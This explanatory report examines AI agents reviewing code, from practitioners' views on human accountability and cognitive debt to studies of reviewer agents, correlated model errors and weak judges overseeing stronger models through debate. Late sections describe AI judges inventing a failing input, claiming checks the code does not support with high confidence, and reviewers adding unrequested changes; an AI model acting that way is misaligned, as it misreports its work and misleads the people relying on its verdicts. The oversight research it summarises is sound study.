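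In the payment example, the agents could read the gateway's documentation about idempotency keys. But if the gateway had ignored those keys during an outage last year and one engineer had spent a weekend refunding customers, the agents couldn't know that. Danjou recommends connecting agents to tickets, design documents and incident reports, which would help if the engineer had filed a report. He still expects some knowledge to stay in people's heads, because documentation is never finished.

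He weakens this safeguard by stepping in as referee only where a colleague has left a comment, which he takes as a sign that unwritten knowledge is involved. If his colleagues also stop reading changes, they will leave fewer comments, and he will lose that sign even where the knowledge still matters.

In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026), Danjou would merge routine library updates automatically if they pass their checks, review refactoring quickly, and keep close review for changes that alter behaviour, touch code many others depend on, or are hard to undo. He adds that no reviewing tool will detect that a correct change is wasted effort because the company plans to drop the feature next quarter.

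Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, takes a similar position in more detail. He bases the amount of human attention a change needs on how much damage it could do, how long the code will live, and how many people will have to understand it. A configuration file change gets an automatic style check and a glance. For payments, he would have tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that part of the system. A developer working alone on a project with no users could reasonably let agents review nearly all of it, provided the tests are real.

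Osmani warns that a loop in which one agent writes, another reviews and a third judges, with nobody watching, can be "very sure and very wrong". He would keep people for accountability, for high-risk decisions and for judging whether a change is worth making. People are also needed because a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. The customer in the invented example who may press "Pay" again after three timeouts is one such case, although the judge there caught it.

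On his own projects, Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, those that need more work and those that are dangerous. He spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and reads the dangerous ones properly. He calls this a different kind of hour from his old review hour, and doesn't claim that it makes review faster. His method depends on the agents sorting correctly, because a dangerous change marked safe gets only a brief look.

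Others would put the human effort earlier still. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect what an agent produces, from people "on the loop", who improve the agent's harness, his term for the specifications, checks and instructions that guide it. To fix the double charge, someone in the loop adds the missing key or tells the agent to add it. Someone on the loop also changes the harness so that every repeated payment request must carry a key and every payment test includes a late timeout. When an agent writes refund code a month later, the harness can catch the same mistake without anyone having to remember it.

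Morris, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also describes agents that recommend improvements to their own harness. As a team grows more confident, it might let some recommendations take effect automatically. He suspects the result for standard work could look much like having no humans in the loop, which would bring his view close to Monperrus's.

How can anyone referee code they haven't read? In October 2026 Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang described how the team behind Claude Code reviews its work, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise stand-in for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, had similarly argued in August that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

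The late-timeout test supports their view, but somebody has to think of such a test, and a person who no longer reads code may get worse at thinking of them. Danjou admits he can't cleanly prove that his agents catch more than he would alone. He compares them with an average good reviewer, who also misses things, and accepts that they will sometimes be wrong.

### The work moves and understanding weakens

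Like Monperrus, the programmer Armin Ronacher observes that agents write code faster than people can review it, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026), he treats review as a queue. If changes arrive faster than a team can deal with them, the backlog keeps growing. For example, if 30 changes arrive and the team reviews 20 each working day, the backlog reaches about 200 after a month. Reviewing 25 a day would only halve the growth.

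Ronacher proposes limiting the number of incoming pull requests. He cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors. OpenClaw, another open-source project, by contrast had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Some of these become impossible to merge while they wait because the rest of the program changes too much.

A supporter of Monperrus would reply that a team could remove the queue by letting agents approve the changes. Ronacher expects agents to review other agents' code before any person sees it. He thinks a person must still understand the result because a machine can't be held responsible. Otherwise, he imagines, customers' complaints will go straight to agents that write fixes, other agents will review them, and people will rubber-stamp them all in the morning. He doesn't claim to know how to prevent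 this, and says only that an accountable person will remain the bottleneck.

GitHub (2025) similarly argues that a person should stay involved in the merge, because that is when somebody agrees to take responsibility for the change. Monperrus would require a named person for regulated code, but he thinks ethical responsibility belongs with the people who set requirements and monitor released software, rather than in routine approval.

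Besides accountability, there is a worry that teams may not understand their own software. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course she taught. The students built their product quickly, but by week eight simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made some design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

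Technical debt is the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey adds two more kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the lack of explicit goals, constraints and reasons to guide how the system develops. Because cognitive debt concerns what people understand and intent debt concerns what they haven't written down, a program can have clean code and plenty of both. Each also makes the other worse. A newcomer can't form a correct idea of a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system can't write its purpose down.

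Storey argues that agents add to cognitive debt partly because people can accept an agent's code without working out how it works. Writing code by hand, even bad code, requires at least a partial picture of how it works. She distinguishes handing over a well-defined task, such as checking spelling, from what the psychologists Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI system's output with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that cognitive surrender raises people's confidence even when the system is wrong, so a team may not notice what it no longer understands.

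Storey values human code review partly because it spreads understanding, and she warns teams against having AI generate their explanations for them. Her warning applies directly to Monperrus's plan to spread knowledge through summaries written by agents. He treats delivering the summary as delivering the knowledge. Storey thinks that much of the understanding comes from producing the explanation, and that a generated one can make it harder to notice what a team doesn't understand.

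In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, Ronacher describes a similar change in how developers talk to each other. Before agents, changing a colleague's code usually meant reading it and asking questions, which showed both people whether they still agreed on how the system worked. Now one developer can have an agent add a new way to log in while another has one rebuild the database, without the two ever talking. Each change may be reasonable on its own, and the program keeps running and growing after the developers have lost their common understanding of it, so no immediate failure warns them.

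This also makes the claim hard to test. If the harm appears only months later, when someone has to fix an outage or take over from a colleague who has left, a team with few faults now could still be in trouble.

Greiler co-wrote the 2015 paper that Monperrus cites against human review. In *From Peer Review to Self-Review*, she observes that much of the first inspection of a change now takes place between one developer and an agent, without the developer's colleagues. When colleagues do see the change, she argues in *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, they still need time to work out what it is for and what it might affect, even if the code is good. A team can therefore have fewer defects to discuss but still have plenty to review.

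Engineering Enablement adds a reason why sorting changes by risk may not protect a team. Each decision to skip human review can be sensible because the change is small and skipping saves time, but over hundreds of changes the team may lose one of its main ways of learning how the program works. In the inequality above, L includes only the hours saved by finding a fault in the change under review, not what the reviewer would have learned for the next one. RADAR's team at Meta acknowledges that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands.

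Critics of this position can answer that programmers have never fully understood their systems, and that many human reviews teach nobody anything. Storey agrees that the problem is old. She says no one person has to understand everything, as long as the team understands enough to make changes safely. But she thinks agents have changed how fast understanding disappears and made the loss harder to spot. She also reports, without claiming to settle the matter, that some practitioners think such understanding often isn't needed at all, and that they compare this to the way managers have always had to trust their teams.

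The people who hold this view don't want to return to reading every line either. *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) recommends clear boundaries between parts of a program, mechanical checks, and human review concentrated where speed creates risk. Osmani could agree with most of that. Storey would also have developers learn code they didn't write by explaining it to each other.

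In November 2026, Storey presented a tool for writing guided explanations of a program (*Cognitive Tours*, Storey, 2026). By default a person writes the explanation, and an agent can point out what is missing or out of date. While preparing the tool for a course, Storey made more than 20 changes in one evening with AI help and recorded none of them in the tool. The next day an agent found that one of her new design decisions contradicted the written record, so a new collaborator would have read the opposite of what the code did. She presents the benefit of writing these explanations by hand as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

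The broader evidence is also mostly testimony. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources written by practitioners. These describe a growing gap between what software does and what its developers understand, with AI as both a cause and a possible remedy. The sources show that this worry is common, but they don't measure how much understanding teams have lost, and the review calls for ways to do so.

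### The facts in dispute

The three groups agree on more than their titles suggest. None of them wants people to read every line of every change, and all of them keep people for the riskiest ones. They part on questions that evidence could at least partly answer:

- Do additional agents find faults that the first one missed, or do they miss the same ones? Monperrus needs them to differ enough that people can stop checking routine changes. Danjou needs less, because he adds his own tests and a last look.
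- Can a judge tell a real fault from a false alarm, and does it know when it is unsure? If it doesn't, the changes that most need a person may never reach one.
- How much can a written explanation preserve of why a change was made? Monperrus and Osmani expect a lot from such records, and Storey doubts that a generated one can replace the work of understanding.
- Is human review really holding up delivery, and by how much? The case for removing people and the case for limiting the inflow both assume that it is.
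- Do people spend less time on review in total once they have sorted the agents' findings, written the specifications and maintained the checks?
- Do developers who approve changes without reading them still examine the agents' verdicts, and can they repair the program when the agents fail?

Whether a person should be accountable for every change is a separate question. Ronacher could accept that agents find more faults than he does and still insist that a person be accountable. Monperrus could accept that teams learn something from review and still think review isn't worth it.

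## Whether more agents find more errors

Every extra agent adds cost and delay, so it is worth adding only if it catches faults that the others would have missed. Qiu and Gill tested whether it does on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. They started with a single agent and added to it step by step until they had Adversarial Review. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The table shows how many of the final programs passed.

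| Method | Agents | All 105 tasks | The 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Qiu and Gill give MARS 85 percent in one passage, but elsewhere they put it five points behind Adversarial Review, which fits the 82 percent in their table.

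Neither self-critique nor a separate reviewer made a difference to the overall score, and the score was slightly lower with two reviewers. Qiu and Gill think self-critique fails because the same model makes the same mistakes in both roles. They suggest that a single reviewer is erratic and may either approve everything without checking or list trivial complaints and miss the real fault. Only MARS and Adversarial Review scored higher than an agent alone.

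MARS and Adversarial Review give the proposer more chances to revise its code than the methods with one or two reviewers, which allow only one edit. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra revisions rather than from the judge in MARS or the critic in Adversarial Review. A single reviewer with more rounds might do as well, but Qiu and Gill didn't test that.

### What a gap of five tasks can prove

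In whole tasks, Adversarial Review solved 91, MARS 86 and the agent without review 81. A different sample of 105 problems would have given somewhat different scores. If each method had worked on its own set of problems, the standard error of the difference between Adversarial Review and MARS would be:

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 105 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 105) ≈ 0.05

The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from five points in favour of MARS to fifteen in favour of Adversarial Review.

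Both methods worked on the same problems, so a sharper test counts only the tasks where their results differ. The published table gives only totals, so the actual split of those tasks is unknown. In the best case for Adversarial Review, it solved five tasks that MARS failed and failed none that MARS solved. If the methods were equally good, each of those five tasks would be a coin toss, and all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. If Adversarial Review instead won ten tasks and lost five, equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large 30 percent of the time.

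The lead of ten tasks over no review is better evidence. If Adversarial Review solved every task that the lone agent solved, plus ten more, luck would produce this lead only 0.2 percent of the time. If it solved 20 tasks that the lone agent failed, but failed 10 that the lone agent solved, the figure would be about 10 percent. Qiu and Gill also chose each new step after seeing how the previous one had done on LiveCodeBench, and a design fitted to one set of problems usually does a little worse on the next.

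### Real bug reports

They then tried three of the methods on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from SWE-bench. The agent has to find the fault in a whole repository and repair it, and hidden tests check the repair. Adversarial Review solved 75.2 percent, MARS 72.6 percent and an agent without review 71.6 percent. The order is the same as on LiveCodeBench, but the gaps are smaller. Adversarial Review's lead over no review is 18 tasks, which would be significant at the 5 percent level in a paired test only if the two methods got different results on fewer than about 75 of the 500 tasks.

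Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. The experiment didn't compare it with using the same number of tokens to let one agent make several attempts and pick the best. Adversarial Review also included a separate review of the plan, which neither of the other methods had. The result therefore supports the method as a whole but can't show how much the critic contributed.

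Qiu and Gill describe one task where the critic clearly helped. In the plotting library Matplotlib, resetting a chart also erased the settings that hid some of its axis labels. MARS and the agent without review both added code to restore the settings after the reset had erased them, in patches of 50 and 45 lines, and both failed the tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first. The critic caught it, and the proposer changed the reset so that it no longer erased the settings, in a patch of about 20 lines that passed the tests.

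In another task, review made the result worse. The task, taken from a bug report for the astronomy library Astropy, was to add one option for writing tables. The agent without review added it in 24 lines and passed. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The proposer then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. A critic that checks only whether a concern is plausible will let concerns like this through, so it also has to check whether anybody asked for the change.

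SWE-bench Verified has known flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is far more than the 18 problems that separate Adversarial Review from no review. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. All three methods faced the same flawed tests, so the tests alone don't explain the ranking, but passing them may depend on guessing what they expect. Qiu and Gill add that the benchmark's tests don't fully measure whether a patch is small or easy to maintain.

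### Eighteen specialists against one agent

In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested a different reason for using several agents. Reviewers look for many kinds of problems, from security holes to unclear names, and each agent could specialize in one kind. Hydra Reviewer, an existing system, uses 18 such agents. Each one writes a comment on its subject, checks that the comment stays on topic, and removes irrelevant material. Another model call then merges the comments into one review. Li and colleagues compared Hydra Reviewer with a single agent whose prompt combined the instructions of all 18.

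They ran both on 328 changes to Java programs, using GPT-4o-mini throughout, and had language models grade the reviews. They also built a second pair whose agents could call tools such as a defect predictor and a style checker. The single agent had all the tools, while the specialists in the team had different checking tools and decided among themselves who should work next.

| | Accurate | Partly accurate | Valid | Tokens per review |
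|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, merged prompt | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Team with tools | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

A review is accurate if it correctly identifies problems and contains no errors or irrelevant material. It is valid if it explicitly asks for a change that would improve the code. In the first pair, the single agent did better on both measures and used about one twenty-ninth as many tokens as the team. In the second pair, the team was accurate more often, but a fifth of its reviews didn't ask for any useful change. A developer might prefer either the agent or the team, depending on whether false alarms or vague remarks waste more time.

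Li and colleagues conclude that single agents match or beat teams. Their evidence is overwhelming on cost but weaker on accuracy than their summary suggests. With 328 changes, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two of these percentages is seven or eight points if the samples are treated as separate. The single agent's lead of 7.2 points in the first pair falls just inside that margin. The team's lead of 11.3 points in the second pair is outside it, though Li and colleagues call the single agent with tools only "slightly" less accurate.

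Another model also rewrote the code by following each review, and 18 automated judges counted the remaining problems. Code based on the specialists' reviews had significantly more problems in 15 of 18 categories. The tool-using team and its single-agent counterpart performed about equally. To check the judges, two experienced Java developers counted problems in 100 patches. Their counts correlated with the judges' at 0.40 to 0.68, depending on the category, which is only moderate agreement for several categories.

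None of this contradicts Qiu and Gill. Li and colleagues tested division of labour, and no agent in their teams was assigned to challenge another agent's review. Their accuracy score also doesn't count missed faults, so a review that names one real fault and overlooks four can still be accurate. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether specialists write better comments, but little about whether they find more errors.

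GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. A newer model might coordinate a team better, but it might also handle a long merged prompt better. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and others in which the advantage of teams shrank on complex tasks as models improved. They also cite earlier work that found discussion between agents helped mainly when the single agent had a weak prompt.

Broader studies have similar findings. According to Li and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and others, 2025) found that teams often fail to beat a strong single agent by a significant margin and can suffer from poor coordination and quality control. Qiu and Gill cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and others, 2025) and an earlier study of debate as evidence that adding agents brings diminishing and sometimes negative returns on complex coding work. This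 is partly because agents that can all write to each other spend effort on coordination and create new ways to fail. For this reason, Qiu and Gill allowed only the reviewer and the critic to communicate with each other.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

A team can coordinate perfectly and still gain little from a second reviewer, if both reviewers overlook the same things. Let p be the chance that a reviewer misses a fault, and suppose it is the same for both. Let φ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. Then:

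P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss a fault. The second is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses, which measures how much more often they miss together than independence would predict. If each reviewer misses 30 percent of faults (p = 0.3), independent reviewers both miss 9 percent. If φ is 0.6, they both miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6 percent, so adding the second reviewer lowers the miss rate by 8.4 percentage points instead of 21.

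Two reviewers can miss the same faults even if they were trained differently, because some faults are harder to see than others. In an invented example with 100 faults, each reviewer misses one in ten of the 75 easy ones and nine in ten of the 25 hard ones, or 30 in all. Even if the reviewers' misses are independent on each fault, they will miss about 21 of the same faults (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81 = 21), which gives a φ of 0.57. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind lowers the number that all of them miss only to about 18. For a fault like the late timeout in the payment example, running a new test may help more than adding a reviewer.

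*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports data from which φ can be estimated. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each of the 30. A new session of the same model, without the earlier conversation, found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, found 64. They found 35 errors in common and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with these success rates would both have missed about 54, so even models from different companies missed the same errors more often than chance predicts. The counts give a φ of about 0.31.

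This figure is rough. Song worked alone, all of the material was in Korean, and only a third of it was code. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and could credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. For the Claude reviews, Song has no raw output to check the records against.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 exam-style multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did more accurate models,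 even when they came from different companies.

The 60 percent can't go into the formula as φ. It measures how often two models make the same mistake once both have failed, whereas φ measures how often they fail on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure closer to φ. It takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share expected by chance at their accuracies, c_exp:

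k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.81 + 0.01), so an observed agreement of 91 percent gives a k of 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k and φ are the same number. Goel and colleagues refine k by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the pattern doesn't come mainly from questions that are hard for every model.

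Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a more accurate Llama model to be right 67 percent of the time. Using a different model as the judge therefore isn't enough if it resembles the proposer's model.

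Answering multiple-choice exam questions is very different from reading a program. Closer evidence comes from N-version programming, an old technique in which independent teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested it with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and found that failures were concentrated in a few families of bugs that recurred across supposedly different versions. Counting shared failures can also understate the problem, because one misunderstanding may cause different failures in different programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore adds a manual search for common causes. Both studies concern agents that write code rather than review it, but an agent that would have written a bug itself seems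 less likely to object to it.

### A reviewer from another company

Models from different companies can miss many of the same errors and still overlap less than models from one company. In Song's experiment, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. When Song tried other pairs of reviews, the worst mixed pair still found slightly more errors than the best Claude pair.

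Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, 76 against 82 on the 29 pieces where all the sessions worked. The difference is well within chance, so the case for mixing is less clear than it looks. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer overall. The matching program also compared findings with Korean descriptions, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. On the ten programs alone, Claude had the higher F1, 0.41 against 0.30 for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt.

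In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run anything. It read the problem and the draft, then returned either a revised program or the draft unchanged.

| Proposer | Reviewer | Passed | Faulty drafts repaired | Sound drafts broken | Cost per task |
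|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 106 | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

Results improved when Claude reviewed code written by GPT-5.5 and worsened when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code. Both changes are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only barely is (p = 0.046). Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's code produced 21 extra passes, but GPT-5.5 reviewing its own code produced 15, so most of the benefit didn't require a second company.

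This effect is surprisingly large, given that self-review made no difference in Qiu and Gill's experiment. Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 checks less while writing and leaves more for a reviewer to catch. It took 39 seconds per task, compared with 86 for Claude. Formatting fixes may also explain part of the effect. In one of the repairs that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution. They don't say how many of the other repairs were of this kind.

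The table also shows why a reviewer can make a good proposer worse. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, r the share of those that the reviewer repairs, and b the share of sound drafts that it breaks. The pass rate then changes by:

qr − (1 − q)b

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, 8.6 percent of the drafts were faulty (q). The review repaired 30 percent of the faulty drafts (r) and broke 12.3 percent of the correct ones (b). The repairs added 2.6 points and the breakages took away 11.2. At those rates, review helps only if more than 29 percent of the drafts are faulty. Ten faulty drafts are too few to estimate the repair rate precisely, but the net effect was clearly negative. As proposers improve, reviewers have fewer faulty drafts to repair and more correct ones to break, so a reviewer whose repair and breakage rates stay the same can go from useful to harmful.

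In one of the 13 breakages, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with a new one that failed. Based on the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues think that harmful reviews tend to rewrite the whole solution and helpful ones to repair a single flaw, but they didn't count how often each happens. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change.

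The setup also had no agent to reject a bad rewrite. A judge that compared the two versions, or ran a test that distinguished them, could have kept the original in those 13 cases. But it might not have recognised them, since the reviewer presumably rated its own version as better.

In this experiment, the cheapest improvement for a team that can choose its proposer was to use Claude without a review. That cost $0.23 per task and solved 106 problems, while GPT-5.5 with a Claude reviewer cost $0.44 and solved 104. But contest problems state everything the program has to do and fit in a single file. In a large codebase, even a strong proposer may not know about a rule written in another file, and a reviewer that reads that file could find errors the proposer missed.

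## When a judge's decision can be trusted

A judge can discard false alarms and bad rewrites only if it can tell them from valid criticisms and good rewrites. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge do this when the judge is a weaker model than the proposer. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could count the judge's mistakes because they checked programs with hidden tests and accepted a puzzle answer only if it matched the correct grid exactly.

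In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer gives an answer and argues for it, and nobody argues against it. Proposer-critic debate adds a critic that uses the same model as the proposer. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer in both setups. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 for wrong answers and its F1 for right ones) from consultancy to debate.

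| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
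| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The critic clearly helped in three pairs, but the change in the other two could have been due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16 points.

In those three pairs, false accepts fell by 7.3 to 10.0 per 100 answers with a critic, and false rejects didn't rise. In the larger Qwen pair, false accepts fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per 100 answers. About 26 of every 100 answers were wrong, so the judge passed about 61 percent of the wrong answers without a critic and 33 percent with one. If a team's proposer submitted 30 faulty changes in every 100 and its judge behaved the same way, about 18 faulty changes would get through without a critic and 10 with one.

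Two studies from 2024 had left it unclear whether debate helps a judge. As Elasky and colleagues summarise them, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and others) found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text that a question was about. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others) found that it helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. A judge that reads only the changed lines of a program is partly like Khan's judges, because a critic that has read the gateway's documentation can tell it something new. In the contest problems and puzzles, nothing was hidden from the judge, so the critic could help only by making it check the answer better.

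### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when working alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The larger Qwen pair easily met the condition about the critic. Its judge had a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it saw only the answer, while the critic's own verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, calculated from the published counts. In the two pairs that didn't gain from debate, the critic was no better than the judge. The difference between the pairs can't be explained by models being better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true of every model.

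To see whether judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read transcripts of correct verdicts and mark those in which the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three pairs that gained, the judge did so in 88 to 100 percent of these verdicts in consultancy and 91 to 100 percent in debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate, and the small Qwen judge in 67 and 53 percent. When these two judges saw only the critic's opening position, without the speeches, the rates dropped to 16 and 25 percent. Apparently they relied on the critic and stopped checking. No person verified the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a few wrong labels would probably not explain a fall from 82 to 31 percent.

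One problem shows what a useful objection looks like. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, from a root with two children (3 + 1 + 1), but the program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's examples, added one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic argued that the program's lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the right limit, built a small test that neither agent had tried, and rejected the program.

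On another problem, the gpt-oss judge had an equally good objection in front of it. The program printed 4 when the input was zero, and the right answer was 1. The critic named that input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge then produced a neat table of checks in which the program handles zero as a special case. The program has no such case. The judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99. Evidently, neither a table of checks nor a high confidence shows that the judge checked the code. (Whether a judge's written reasons are ever its real ones is a separate problem.)

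Judges also made false accepts and false rejects in different ways. In at least 89 percent of false accepts on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it. In false accepts on the programs, the judge often ran through only the inputs the debaters had supplied, or just restated their claims. False rejects usually involved more effort, since the judge had argued its way to a wrong conclusion. Telling a judge to work harder may therefore reduce false accepts but increase false rejects.

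### What the debate results can support

Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The pairs that gained also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

At least for the programs, extra text and computing don't explain why a critic's objections help the judge. A second proposer that defended its own answer added both, but it didn't help the larger Qwen judge and made the small one worse.

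Rebuttals added nothing either. In the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether they read the full debate or only the critic's opening position. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used 60,300 tokens per problem and the shorter form used 30,600. In the small Qwen pair, the rebuttals did change verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the error rate hardly changed. A team that only wants a verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals, though they might still be useful when the critic's objection depends on a fact that the proposer knows and the critic doesn't.

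The results also depended on the judge's instructions. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen judge sometimes rejected correct programs that both debaters had accepted. It rejected one on the grounds that it would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line just above prevents this. The prompt required the judge to work through an example itself and demand a concrete failing input, and the judge seems to have made one up. Removing the prompt's four special rules raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed it in debate. About half of the critic's apparent benefit had therefore come from the original prompt lowering the judge's scores when there was no critic. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts couldn't be parsed. Neither prompt was better for both judges, so a team that changes its judge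 model has to test the prompt again.

Using the larger model as the judge had an even bigger effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, macro-F1 in consultancy was 0.81, and debate added only 3.3 points. When the prompt was also simpler, debate added 1.9 points, and the gain was no longer significant. A team that can afford to run its best model as the critic could try it as the judge first.

In the pairs that gained, judges who had seen the critic's position scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1, so on average the researchers could have used the critic's verdict and skipped the judge. The original proposal by Irving and colleagues included a separate judge because people might not be able to trust the debaters. This experiment doesn't test that case, because its prompts told the critic that it would do well by being right. The practical reason to keep a judge in a software team is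 that it can do things the critic's opinion can't replace, such as ordering a test or sending a change to a person.

### When two agents agree

It is tempting to treat agreement between a proposer and a critic as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on how often the critic would also have agreed if the answer were wrong:

odds of a right answer after agreement = odds before × P(agrees | right) / P(agrees | wrong)

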